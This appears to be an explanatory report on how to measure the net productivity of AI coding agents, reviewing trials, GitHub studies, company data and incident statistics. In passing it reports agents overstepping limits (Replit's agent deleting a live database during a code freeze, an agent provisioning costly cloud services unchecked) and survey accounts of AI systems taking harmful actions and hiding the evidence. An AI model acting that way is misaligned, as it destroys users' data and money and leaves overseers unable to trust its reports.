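# Measuring the net productivity of AI coding agents when rare failures are catastrophic

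## What does net productivity mean when an agent can cause a large loss?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and calls other software to complete a programming task. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes it as a loop around a large language model, in which the model requests an action, such as reading a file or running the tests, receives the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin are examples. Firms pay for such agents because they save developers time on most tasks. Occasionally, though, an agent deletes data or takes a service down, and one such incident can cost more than the agent gained on thousands of ordinary tasks. Net productivity is therefore the value an agent adds, minus the cost of running it and checking its work, minus the change in expected losses from incidents, all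 compared with doing the work without it.

Autocomplete, the older kind of AI programming tool, could not cause a large loss by itself. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort the tools by how closely a person supervises them. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot brought into wide use from June 2022, proposes code while the developer types. A synchronous agent edits files and runs code while the developer watches and approves. An asynchronous agent takes a whole task, works unattended and returns a pull request, which is a code change submitted for review and merging.

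A wrong autocomplete suggestion can't harm anything until a developer accepts and runs it, whereas an agent runs code itself. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, call this a shift from suggestion to execution and treat it as the main source of the failures they study, because a mistake can change code, configuration or infrastructure before a human intervenes. For example, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze.

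In a smaller case from their collection, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the pricing tiers, and it provisioned an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month along with duplicates of existing services. The task looked finished, but six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

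How much damage an agent can do depends on its access as well as its autonomy. GitHub's asynchronous agent, as Demirer and colleagues describe it, runs on a cloud virtual machine and produces a draft that a person can read before merging. An agent in a developer's own terminal works under closer supervision, but it may have access to any credentials available in that terminal. Judging which of the two is more dangerous requires knowing what each can access.

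### What productivity studies count

Researchers use "productivity" to mean at least four different quantities. Time per task is the most direct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares how long developers take with and without AI. Some participants reported that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, so a difference in time may not reflect a difference in value. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate how long an unaided engineer would have taken to produce the merged pull requests in OpenAI's Codex repository. It treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

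Other studies count code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) counts commits (recorded bundles of edits) and lines added, and uses warnings from automated code scanners to measure quality.

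A third quantity, the amount of software released, increases much less. Among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues estimate that all three generations of tools together increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

Employers want value created, which is also the hardest quantity to observe. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people taking on work that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long, even though it doesn't matter much to the project.

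None of these figures subtracts incident losses, for different reasons. A timer stops when the task is finished, and the Azure bill came six months after that. A count of changes can even rise because of a failure, since an agent's breaking change and the developer's fix each add one. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests did rise faster than pull requests overall, but they could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. An emergency patch likewise adds to the count of releases. One of METR's main questions about value concerned the work a person had delivered in the previous month, so it would capture a rare disaster only if one occurred that month.

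He et al. acknowledge that their quality measures, such as the share of changes that developers later reverse, miss incidents. Demirer et al. infer software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

### The accounting identity

The missing cost belongs in a calculation like this one, taken over a year:

```
net value = change in value of work done
            − added tool, review and repair costs
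            − change in expected loss

change in expected loss = (N1 × p1 × S1) − (N0 × p0 × S0)
```

N is the number of tasks, p is the incident rate per task and S is the mean cost of an incident. The subscript 1 stands for the organisation with agents and 0 for the same organisation without them. N1 includes every task done once agents are in use, even those people still do by hand, because agents can also affect the safety of that work, for instance by taking up reviewers' attention.

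The value term should be in money, not hours or pull requests. A common shortcut is to multiply the hours saved by the developer's wage, which assumes that the developer spends those hours on work worth that wage.

Tool costs are no longer negligible. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Repair covers routine fixes, so an organisation has to decide where a routine repair ends and an incident begins. Almost any dividing line works as long as each cost is counted only once.

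Less checking saves reviewers' time but may raise expected loss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations with public code, pull requests with traceable AI use got human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. He et al. found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month. At their company, however, the overall share of pull requests that got human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got automated review rose to about 84%. In either case, the time saved is visible immediately, but any matching rise in expected loss might not show for years.

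### Frequency, severity and exposure

The terms in the loss calculation come from insurance. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, measured in units such as tasks, pull requests, or hours of agent operation. Frequency is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Severity is the loss from one incident. Expected loss is exposure times frequency times mean severity.

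Estimating how often agents cause safety failures requires knowing how many tasks they attempted as well as how many failures occurred. Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures, but nobody knows how many tasks produced them. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to agents as of 1 December 2026, but dividing the 547 failures by that total would give a very small, meaningless rate. Users can report failures from private projects, many failures presumably go unreported, and the units differ from agent to agent. An agent that deletes a database in the middle of a session may also leave no commit.

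For net productivity, an incident is severe only if it costs more than the gain from a very large number of ordinary tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas instead grade incidents on a five-point scale of damage and repair effort, and they gave the $2,400 Azure bill the top grade, critical. That grade is reasonable for a bill about eighty times too large, but the loss is too small to be severe in terms of net productivity.

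The severity in the formula must also be the mean, which can be very different from the median. Suppose that 99 incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. The median is $1,000, which is what a developer should expect from a typical incident. The mean is about $101,000, and nearly all of it comes from the $10 million incident. An organisation that budgeted the median for each incident would set aside about 1% of what it needed. A severity distribution has a heavy tail when a few very large losses account for much of the total.

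### The human baseline and the volume effect

People also cause losses, for example by running the wrong command on the wrong server. The human baseline, N0 × p0 × S0, is the expected loss from doing the work without agents. Only the difference between the expected loss with agents and this baseline counts against an agent, or for it if agents turn out to be safer.

Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives a worked example with assumed inputs. Without AI, a firm makes 50 deployments a year, 5% of them fail, each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. With AI, the firm makes 56 deployments and 6% fail, so the expected loss rises to $1.344 million. The loss attributable to AI is the $344,000 difference, and counting the whole $1.344 million would overstate it almost fourfold.

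Measuring a baseline is harder than assuming one because the agents' tasks have to be comparable to the developers'. If developers give agents routine changes and keep risky database migrations for themselves, agents can have a lower incident rate even if they are less reliable. He et al. raise this concern about their own data, since the changes the company labels as AI-written may tend to be safer ones.

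Google's $344,000 has two sources, which a little algebra separates:

```
change in expected loss = (N1 − N0) × p0 × S0
                          + N1 × (p1 × S1 − p0 × S0)
```

The top line is the volume effect, the loss from doing more tasks at the old risk per task. In the example, six more deployments at the old failure rate add $120,000 in losses. The remaining $224,000 comes from the rise in that rate.

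An organisation that tracks only its failure rate will not see the volume effect. A team that makes 10,000 changes a year and has one serious incident per 5,000 changes, at a mean cost of $50,000, has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If agents double the number of changes and the rate per change stays the same, the expected loss doubles to $200,000. The extra $100,000 works out at $10 for each of the 10,000 extra changes. If each extra change is worth $100 after its other costs, the team is $900,000 a year better off despite the extra incidents.

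If an incident costs $5 million on average, the same calculation gives an expected incident cost of $1,000 per extra change, and the team loses $9 million a year in expectation. For any severity, there is a break-even incident rate at which the expected loss equals the gain.

He and colleagues' data show something like the volume effect for mild failures. As AI use spread, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise, but the number of reversals per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. A reversal usually does little harm, and these data do not imply that severe incidents grew as much as reversals did.

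Whether the extra changes are worth their extra risk depends on what they are. Demirer and colleagues found a gap between commits and releases, which suggests that value grows more slowly than activity. If exposure depends on how many commands an agent runs, risk could grow with activity while value grows with releases. If most serious incidents happen at release, exposure has grown much less. Which of these is true is an open empirical question, and the choice of denominator can greatly change the answer.

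### Whose account is it?

The person who saves time by using an agent is often not the one who bears the loss when it fails. METR notes that employers, rather than employed workers, capture most of the value of AI tools. A developer might save part of an afternoon and, at worst, have an unpleasant week after a failure, while the firm gets the output, pays for the tools and bears the losses from downtime.

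Google's calculation values an hour of downtime at the revenue the firm loses plus its other costs, such as damage to its reputation. It includes customers' losses only to the extent that they lead to losses for the firm.

Suppose an agent at a software vendor causes an outage that costs the vendor's customers $1 million in lost sales, and the vendor refunds them $50,000. The vendor loses $50,000 and the customers lose $950,000. The refund only shifts part of the loss to the vendor, so society as a whole still loses $1 million. If such an outage happens once a year on average and the agent otherwise gains the vendor $200,000 a year, the vendor gains an average of $150,000 a year overall. Society loses an average of $800,000 a year, unless the customers also benefit from the faster development.

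The choice of whose losses to count also determines which incidents qualify as catastrophic, meaning that they threaten the organisation or do lasting harm to others. A leak of customer records might cost a large vendor only a few days' revenue but permanently harm some of the people in the records, who never chose to use an agent.

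## How much do coding agents raise output, and what did the studies count?

Published estimates of what AI tools do for programmers range from a 19% slowdown to a near-tripling of commits. Some of the variation arises because the tools improved greatly between early 2025 and mid-2026, and the rest because the studies differed in who took part and what the researchers counted. What they counted also determines whether an incident could have affected the estimate. The latest data in the studies below are from June 2026, so none of them covers models released since then.

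### METR's randomised trials

The slowdown, the oldest of these results, comes from a trial that METR ran with tools from February to June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks averaged two hours each. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

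The outcome was the time developers reported spending on the task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. Becker and colleagues define the effect as

```
S = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time with AI disallowed) − 1
```

and estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

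The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Studies that count code changes don't rule this out. However, the trial covered only experts working on code they knew well, with tools that are now far out of date.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the trial by itself doesn't establish that AI saved time.

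METR nevertheless thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Developers had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing share would not agree to that, at least not for $50 an hour (the first trial paid $150). Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

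A trial can miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 24 minutes each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 13.6, a saving of 32%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving.

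Some developers were also less likely to finish a submitted task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Agents made time harder to record because developers would work on something else while an agent ran. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. It could randomise whole developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but METR expects that more of them would decline to take part.

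The missing tasks may also matter for incidents. An agent is likely to get little supervision on a task that the developer expects it to finish almost alone, so the trial may have missed some of the riskiest sessions as well as the most productive ones.

### From commits to releases

Researchers who work from existing records don't have to ask anyone to give up AI, but without random assignment they must find a fair comparison some other way. Demirer and colleagues first had to work out when each developer on GitHub had started using each tool. For example, they identified users of OpenAI's Codex by pull requests from branches whose names begin with "codex/", and users of Claude Code by CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for that tool. For some of Microsoft's own tools, they had internal usage records.

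The researchers then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because those who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They compared the weekly activity of each pair from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after, a design called a matched event study.

The effect shrinks at each step towards finished software. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adopting synchronous agents, developers changed 741% more lines of code and made 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The totals of 180% for commits and 30% for releases also include the effect of autocomplete. The commit total includes asynchronous agents too. These agents can't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues count their effect on releases as zero.

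Even the 180% is easy to misread, because it averages individual developers' percentage increases. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. In the data, synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

The estimate for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which leaves 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. Their releases rose by 29%. The estimated increases were 1.3% for GitHub's synchronous agent and 0.2% for Codex, neither distinguishable from zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or its early adopters may be more skilled, and the study's design can't separate these explanations.

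Developers may also adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look productive. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, had an effect of 23%. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% effect for synchronous agents would remain.

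To explain why the gains shrink, they model software production as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, such as review and integration. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A while the work put in at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor

```
G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ),   where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ
```

Here θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in its input, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra input can replace work at that stage. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25. With those values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. They call the model highly stylised and the values suggestive.

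If human review is one of the bottlenecks, a firm that wants more releases has a reason to loosen review, even though that may raise its expected losses.

### Pull requests inside two companies

He and his colleagues observed this at the company that had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 adopted AI tools and 113 never did.

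Comparing early adopters directly with other developers would be misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they had the tools. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while colleagues go from 20 to 22. The adopter's output grew by a factor of 1.30 and the colleagues' by 1.10, so the estimated effect of adoption is 1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18, an increase of about 18%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it is "staggered" here because people adopted at different times.

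In their preferred version, the equation for developer i in month t is

```
log(pull requests) = a_i + g_t + b1 × Adopted + b2 × log(1 + past AI-written lines) + error
```

Here a_i is the developer's usual level, and g_t captures whatever affected everyone that month. The jump at adoption is b1, and b2 is the further gain as use accumulates. He et al. estimate a jump of about 12%. Including the later gain, output at April 2026 usage was about 1.5 times its level before adoption. Developers in the top quarter of AI use roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although high productivity may lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

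The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that this fits the slowdown METR measured on mature projects.

The design can't prove that AI caused the whole gain. It assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was not trending upward before adoption, which supports the assumption. However, a developer who started using AI might have begun to work differently in the same month for other reasons. For example, they may have worked longer hours, though extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The b2 term is weaker evidence than b1, because developers who ship more code for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written lines.

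The estimated effect also depends on the statistical method. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, their baseline method gave an increase of 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These two methods may understate the effect, because they treat any improvement that reached everyone at once, such as a better model, as part of the general trend over time. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output per developer by between 1.5 and 2.09, and that their data don't support a narrower range. They regard the company, which set no limit on spending for AI tools, as close to a best case.

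A study at Microsoft found a smaller increase. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a terminal. The study selected engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 and counted their merged pull requests over 115 days. It used synthetic control to estimate how many they would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used them. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

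All of these engineers already had access to Copilot in their code editors, including some agentic features, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to existing AI tools. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap widely, so it did not clearly fade. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up rollout date in October 2025 and found no effect.

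They also compared each engineer's output in weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days, and 50% more when they used them on five or more, though people may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are easy. Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users, the reverse of the ranking on public GitHub. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may suit the way Microsoft works. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they disclose this as a possible influence on their interpretation.

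### Review and reversals

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviewers coped partly by looking less closely. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month.

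He et al. found that reversals did not grow as a share of pull requests. They also found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. If thinner review had let through many more faulty changes, reversals and quick repairs should have become more common. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

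It provides much less evidence about severe incidents. A reversal counts once, whether it removed a misspelt label or ended a day-long outage, so the worst failure in the company's history would barely change the rate. The measure of follow-up fixes counts only those the original author makes within two weeks, so a repair by an on-call colleague doesn't count against the change that caused the damage. The reversal rate for individual developers counts the reversals each person writes, but the person who undoes a change may not be the one who made it. A security hole that nobody notices for six months appears in neither measure.

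### Why time saved overstates value

Pull requests are real output, even if their value is unclear, but estimates of time saved also require a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. METR made such estimates from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts unaided. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, measured in ten-minute windows containing at least one typed message.

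The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of more than two agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the model's estimates against, and the model was typically within a factor of two or three of them.

METR regards even an accurate ratio as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. One reason is that people don't use Claude Code all day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and sits in meetings for four hours is only 2.5 times as productive overall. Another is that AI changes which tasks people choose. Of eight pull requests that METR examined, the staff member would not have done 3.5 without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight unaided.

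Epoch AI used a similar method on OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the repository's core contributors' working days produced output that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours. A year later the share was 8%.

The choice of tasks inflates the figures. Suppose a developer can fix bugs, which is worth $100 an hour to her firm, or build internal tools, which is worth $25 an hour. Without AI, she fixes bugs all day and produces $800 in an eight-hour day. With AI, she can fix bugs 1.5 times as fast and build tools 8 times as fast, so bug fixing is worth $150 an hour and tool building $200. If there is plenty of both kinds of work, she switches to tools and produces $1,600 a day, twice as much as before.

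Her value has doubled, but a measure of time saved would count her day as 64 hours of work done in eight. Multiplying the 56 saved hours by her old rate of $100 an hour gives a gain of $5,600 a day, when the firm has gained only $800. Over 250 working days, a firm that believed the larger figure would think it could absorb a $1.4 million incident for each such developer and still break even, but the actual limit is $200,000.

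METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) treats the problem in general. Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those the person does once AI is available. "Uplift" is METR's word for the factor by which AI raises productivity. According to *Task Substitution and Uplift*, there is reason to expect that

```
uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks
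```

In the example, the three figures are 1.5, 2 and 8. The developer could have kept fixing bugs and gained a factor of 1.5, so she would switch to other work only if it was at least as valuable. The factor of 8 is too high because, without AI, she would have spent 64 hours on something more valuable than building tools.

Starting from old tasks doesn't remove the problem entirely. METR discusses an estimate based on a standard list of occupational tasks from before AI. In that estimate, Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, which translates into an output gain of about 17% after weighting by the share of work affected. METR thinks even 17% is probably too high, because each entry on the list covers many specific jobs and people bring Claude the ones it does well. Since the list predates AI, the estimate would otherwise be a lower bound.

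Asking people directly about value avoids some of this but relies on their judgement. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and they reported a larger gain in speed than in value, which is consistent with the inequality. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

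The size of the reported gains is open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and participants in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. It could inspect public output for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

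### Which results could an incident have changed?

An incident could affect these measures indirectly. If an agent had destroyed a developer's files mid-task in one of METR's trials, the recovery time would have counted as time with AI. In the studies of pull requests, a serious outage might reduce output while engineers dealt with it, but not in proportion to its cost. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say their measure may miss harm to quality.

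The transcript method gives failed work a value of zero minutes, so an agent that wiped a database would score the same as one that wrote a useless draft. Demirer and colleagues' data don't include activity that users later deleted, so a project that someone abandoned after a disaster and removed from GitHub would be missing.

METR's survey came closest to asking about harm. It collected reports of AI systems taking harmful actions and trying to hide the evidence, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse the reports for its published results.

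| Study | Period | Unit | Outcome | Follow-up | Could outages, data loss or security harm have entered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | Task | Reported working time | Until the task was finished, including review | Only as extra working time on the task |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025 | Task | Reported working time | Until the task was finished | Only as extra working time on the task |
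| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters from 2022 and 2025 | Developer-week | Lines, commits, pull requests, releases | 30 weeks | Only through changes in activity or app use; deleted activity is missing |
| He and colleagues | January 2024–April 2026 | Developer-month | Pull requests, reversals, follow-up fixes | Up to 14 months after adoption; 14 days for follow-up fixes | Partly, as a reversal or fix, with no measure of its cost |
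| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January–April 2026 | Engineer-day | Pull requests merged within 28 days | 115 days | Only through the number of pull requests |
| METR, transcripts | January 2026 | Person-day | Estimated unaided time divided by time spent | Same day | Failed work scores zero; recovery time counts only if spent in Claude Code |
| Epoch AI | April 2025–June 2026 | Contributor-day | Estimated unaided hours behind merged changes | None after merging | No direct route; a repair adds hours of output |
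| METR, survey | February–April 2026 | Respondent | Self-reported speed and value | About a month of work | Yes, if respondents allowed for it; METR has not analysed the separate reports of harm |

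## Do delivery measures and return calculators count severe failures?

Many software teams already track how often their releases fail. The standard measures come from DORA, a research programme at Google that studies how organisations deliver software, and three of them concern failures:

```
change failure rate = releases that degrade service / all releases
rework rate         = unplanned releases made to fix an incident / all releases
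recovery time       = average hours from a failed release to restored service
```

These measures come closer to measuring incident losses than a count of pull requests does, but none includes the cost of a failure. Suppose two teams each make 1,000 releases a year, and 50 of each team's releases degrade service. Team A's failures cost $2,000 each, or $100,000 in total. Team B has 49 failures that also cost $2,000 each, and one faulty release that deletes a month of customer orders. Its engineers restore service within two hours from an old backup, but the orders cannot be recovered, and refunds, lost sales and legal claims come to $9.9 million. Team B loses about $10 million, a hundred times as much as Team A.

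Both teams have a change failure rate of 5%. If every failure took two hours and one emergency release to fix, the teams also have the same recovery time and rework rate.

Recovery time would have reflected a long outage. If Team B's worst failure had taken 200 hours to fix, its average recovery time would have risen from two hours to about six. But recovery time only covers the period until the service works again, so it doesn't count any harm that remains after that.

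Some severe incidents don't involve a failed release. If an agent deletes a production database during a task, the team hasn't released anything, so its change failure rate stays the same. The rate can also miss a theft of customer records, because a thief can copy them without degrading the service.

The change failure rate also depends on how many code changes a team puts in each release. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a release with five changes fails 4.9% of the time and one with ten fails 9.6% of the time. A team that releases more often can lower its rate and still have more failures, for example by going from 50 failures in 1,000 releases to 80 in 2,000.

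### DORA's 2025 survey

DORA's 2025 report draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Respondents who used AI more tended to report higher throughput and more "software delivery instability", DORA's term for unreliable releases. Google notes that only one of the ten outcomes DORA compared, individual effectiveness, was more strongly associated with AI use than instability was.

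The same survey linked AI use to better code quality, which seems to conflict with less reliable releases. Google's explanation is that AI produces more code, faster, which can overwhelm manual review and the systems that test and release software. A team could then have more failures even if the average change had improved.

The survey doesn't support Google's further inference that developers lose less time to instability than they gain in effectiveness. Google infers this because the effect on effectiveness is larger, but DORA standardised the effects, expressing each one relative to how much that outcome varies among respondents. A small shift in one outcome can therefore take up more hours than a large shift in another saves. With a severe failure, the developers' hours may also be a minor part of the loss.

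The survey can't establish that AI caused the instability, since teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as working on newer products. It also doesn't measure how much the reported failures cost.

### Incidents per pull request in the Faros data

Records from engineering systems don't rely on people's impressions. Faros, which sells software for monitoring and managing AI coding, analyzed two years of its customers' records in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), covering 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%.

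Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use and calculated the percentage change. Comparing a team with itself removes permanent differences between teams, but AI use has grown over time, so the low-use quarters will usually be the earlier ones. If a team's product gained customers over those two years, or the team began to log incidents more thoroughly, the resulting rise in recorded incidents would look like an effect of AI. Faros does not describe a control group of teams whose AI use stayed the same, which would help separate these causes.

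The report includes only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so it omits measures that barely moved. Faros also excluded outliers. This reasonably stops a few unusual teams from dominating an average, but it could remove some of the worst periods for incidents.

The firm also has a commercial interest in the result. It tells customers they need better visibility into AI-written code and more control over it, and it sells products for both. The figures may still be right, but nobody outside the firm can check them without the underlying data.

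#### Do the incident figures fit together?

If monthly incidents rose to 1.579 times their old level and incidents per pull request to 3.427 times, the number of pull requests must have changed by a factor of

```
1.579 / 3.427 ≈ 0.46
```

This is a fall of 54%, yet Faros also reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. All three figures could describe the same group of teams as a whole only if the number of developers had fallen by about 60%, which is hard to believe.

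The bug figures don't have this problem. Bugs rose by 54% per developer and 28.7% per pull request, which implies about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the reported 16.2%.

One possible explanation is that the companies that link incidents to pull requests are not the same ones that supplied the monthly totals. Faros required data from only six companies to report a measure, and its figures on release frequency come from about 10% of the dataset.

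Averaging could also produce the mismatch, even if every figure came from the same teams. Percentage changes that are averaged across teams don't have to multiply together correctly, as two invented teams show:

| | Pull requests a month | Incidents a month | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 → 20 (−80%) | 10 → 12 (+20%) | 0.10 → 0.60 (+500%) |
| Team B | 100 → 212 (+112%) | 10 → 20 (+100%) | 0.10 → 0.094 (−6%) |
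| Average of the two changes | +16% | +60% | +247% |
| Both teams together | 200 → 232 (+16%) | 20 → 32 (+60%) | 0.10 → 0.138 (+38%) |

The averages are very close to the published figures, but the two teams together had only 38% more incidents per pull request. Nearly all of the 247% comes from Team A, which merged far fewer pull requests than before.

The real data may not look like this, and only team-level figures could show whether they do. But if the published figures for monthly incidents and merges describe the whole sample, and the number of developers stayed constant, then incidents per pull request rose by about 36% (1.579/1.162 ≈ 1.36). An organisation estimating its own losses would get a very different result from a 36% rise than from a 243% rise.

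Pull requests also became 51.3% larger on average, so if incidents per pull request rose by only 36%, incidents per changed line may have fallen. Faros has not adjusted its incident figures for pull request size but says it intends to examine the question.

*The Acceleration Whiplash* describes the 242.7% as a rise in the probability of an incident for each merged pull request. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* corrects this, saying that the figure is a ratio, that one pull request can be linked to several incidents, and that an incident need not come from the latest merge. It defines an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches real users, so a five-minute outage and the loss of a customer database each count once.

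The data mostly cover developers who use AI tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and submit the results themselves. Agents that work alone opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the data also provide little evidence about them.

#### Incidents and reversals

The rise in incidents per pull request is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that reversals did not grow as a share of pull requests. Engineers can end an incident without reversing a pull request, for example by changing a setting or writing a new fix. They can also reverse a change that never caused an incident.

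The study by He and colleagues had a comparison group for output but covered only one company, while the Faros study covered many companies but had no control group. Both found that the total number of failures rose, and neither measured what the failures cost.

Spotify's experience suggests that the volume of code changes alone can strain reliability. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes Spotify merges each month more than doubled with AI, which led the company to review its quality and reliability controls. Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, attributes the strain to the pace of change and not to poor AI-written code (Singer, in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*). An executive has reasons to defend the company's code, but volume alone could produce such a strain.

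### The Speed Trap

Faros published a second report later in 2026, *The Speed Trap*, using the latest 12 months of data from 22,000 developers. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) summarises the results, and the incident figures look very different:

| Reported change | *The Acceleration Whiplash* | *The Speed Trap* |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
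| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
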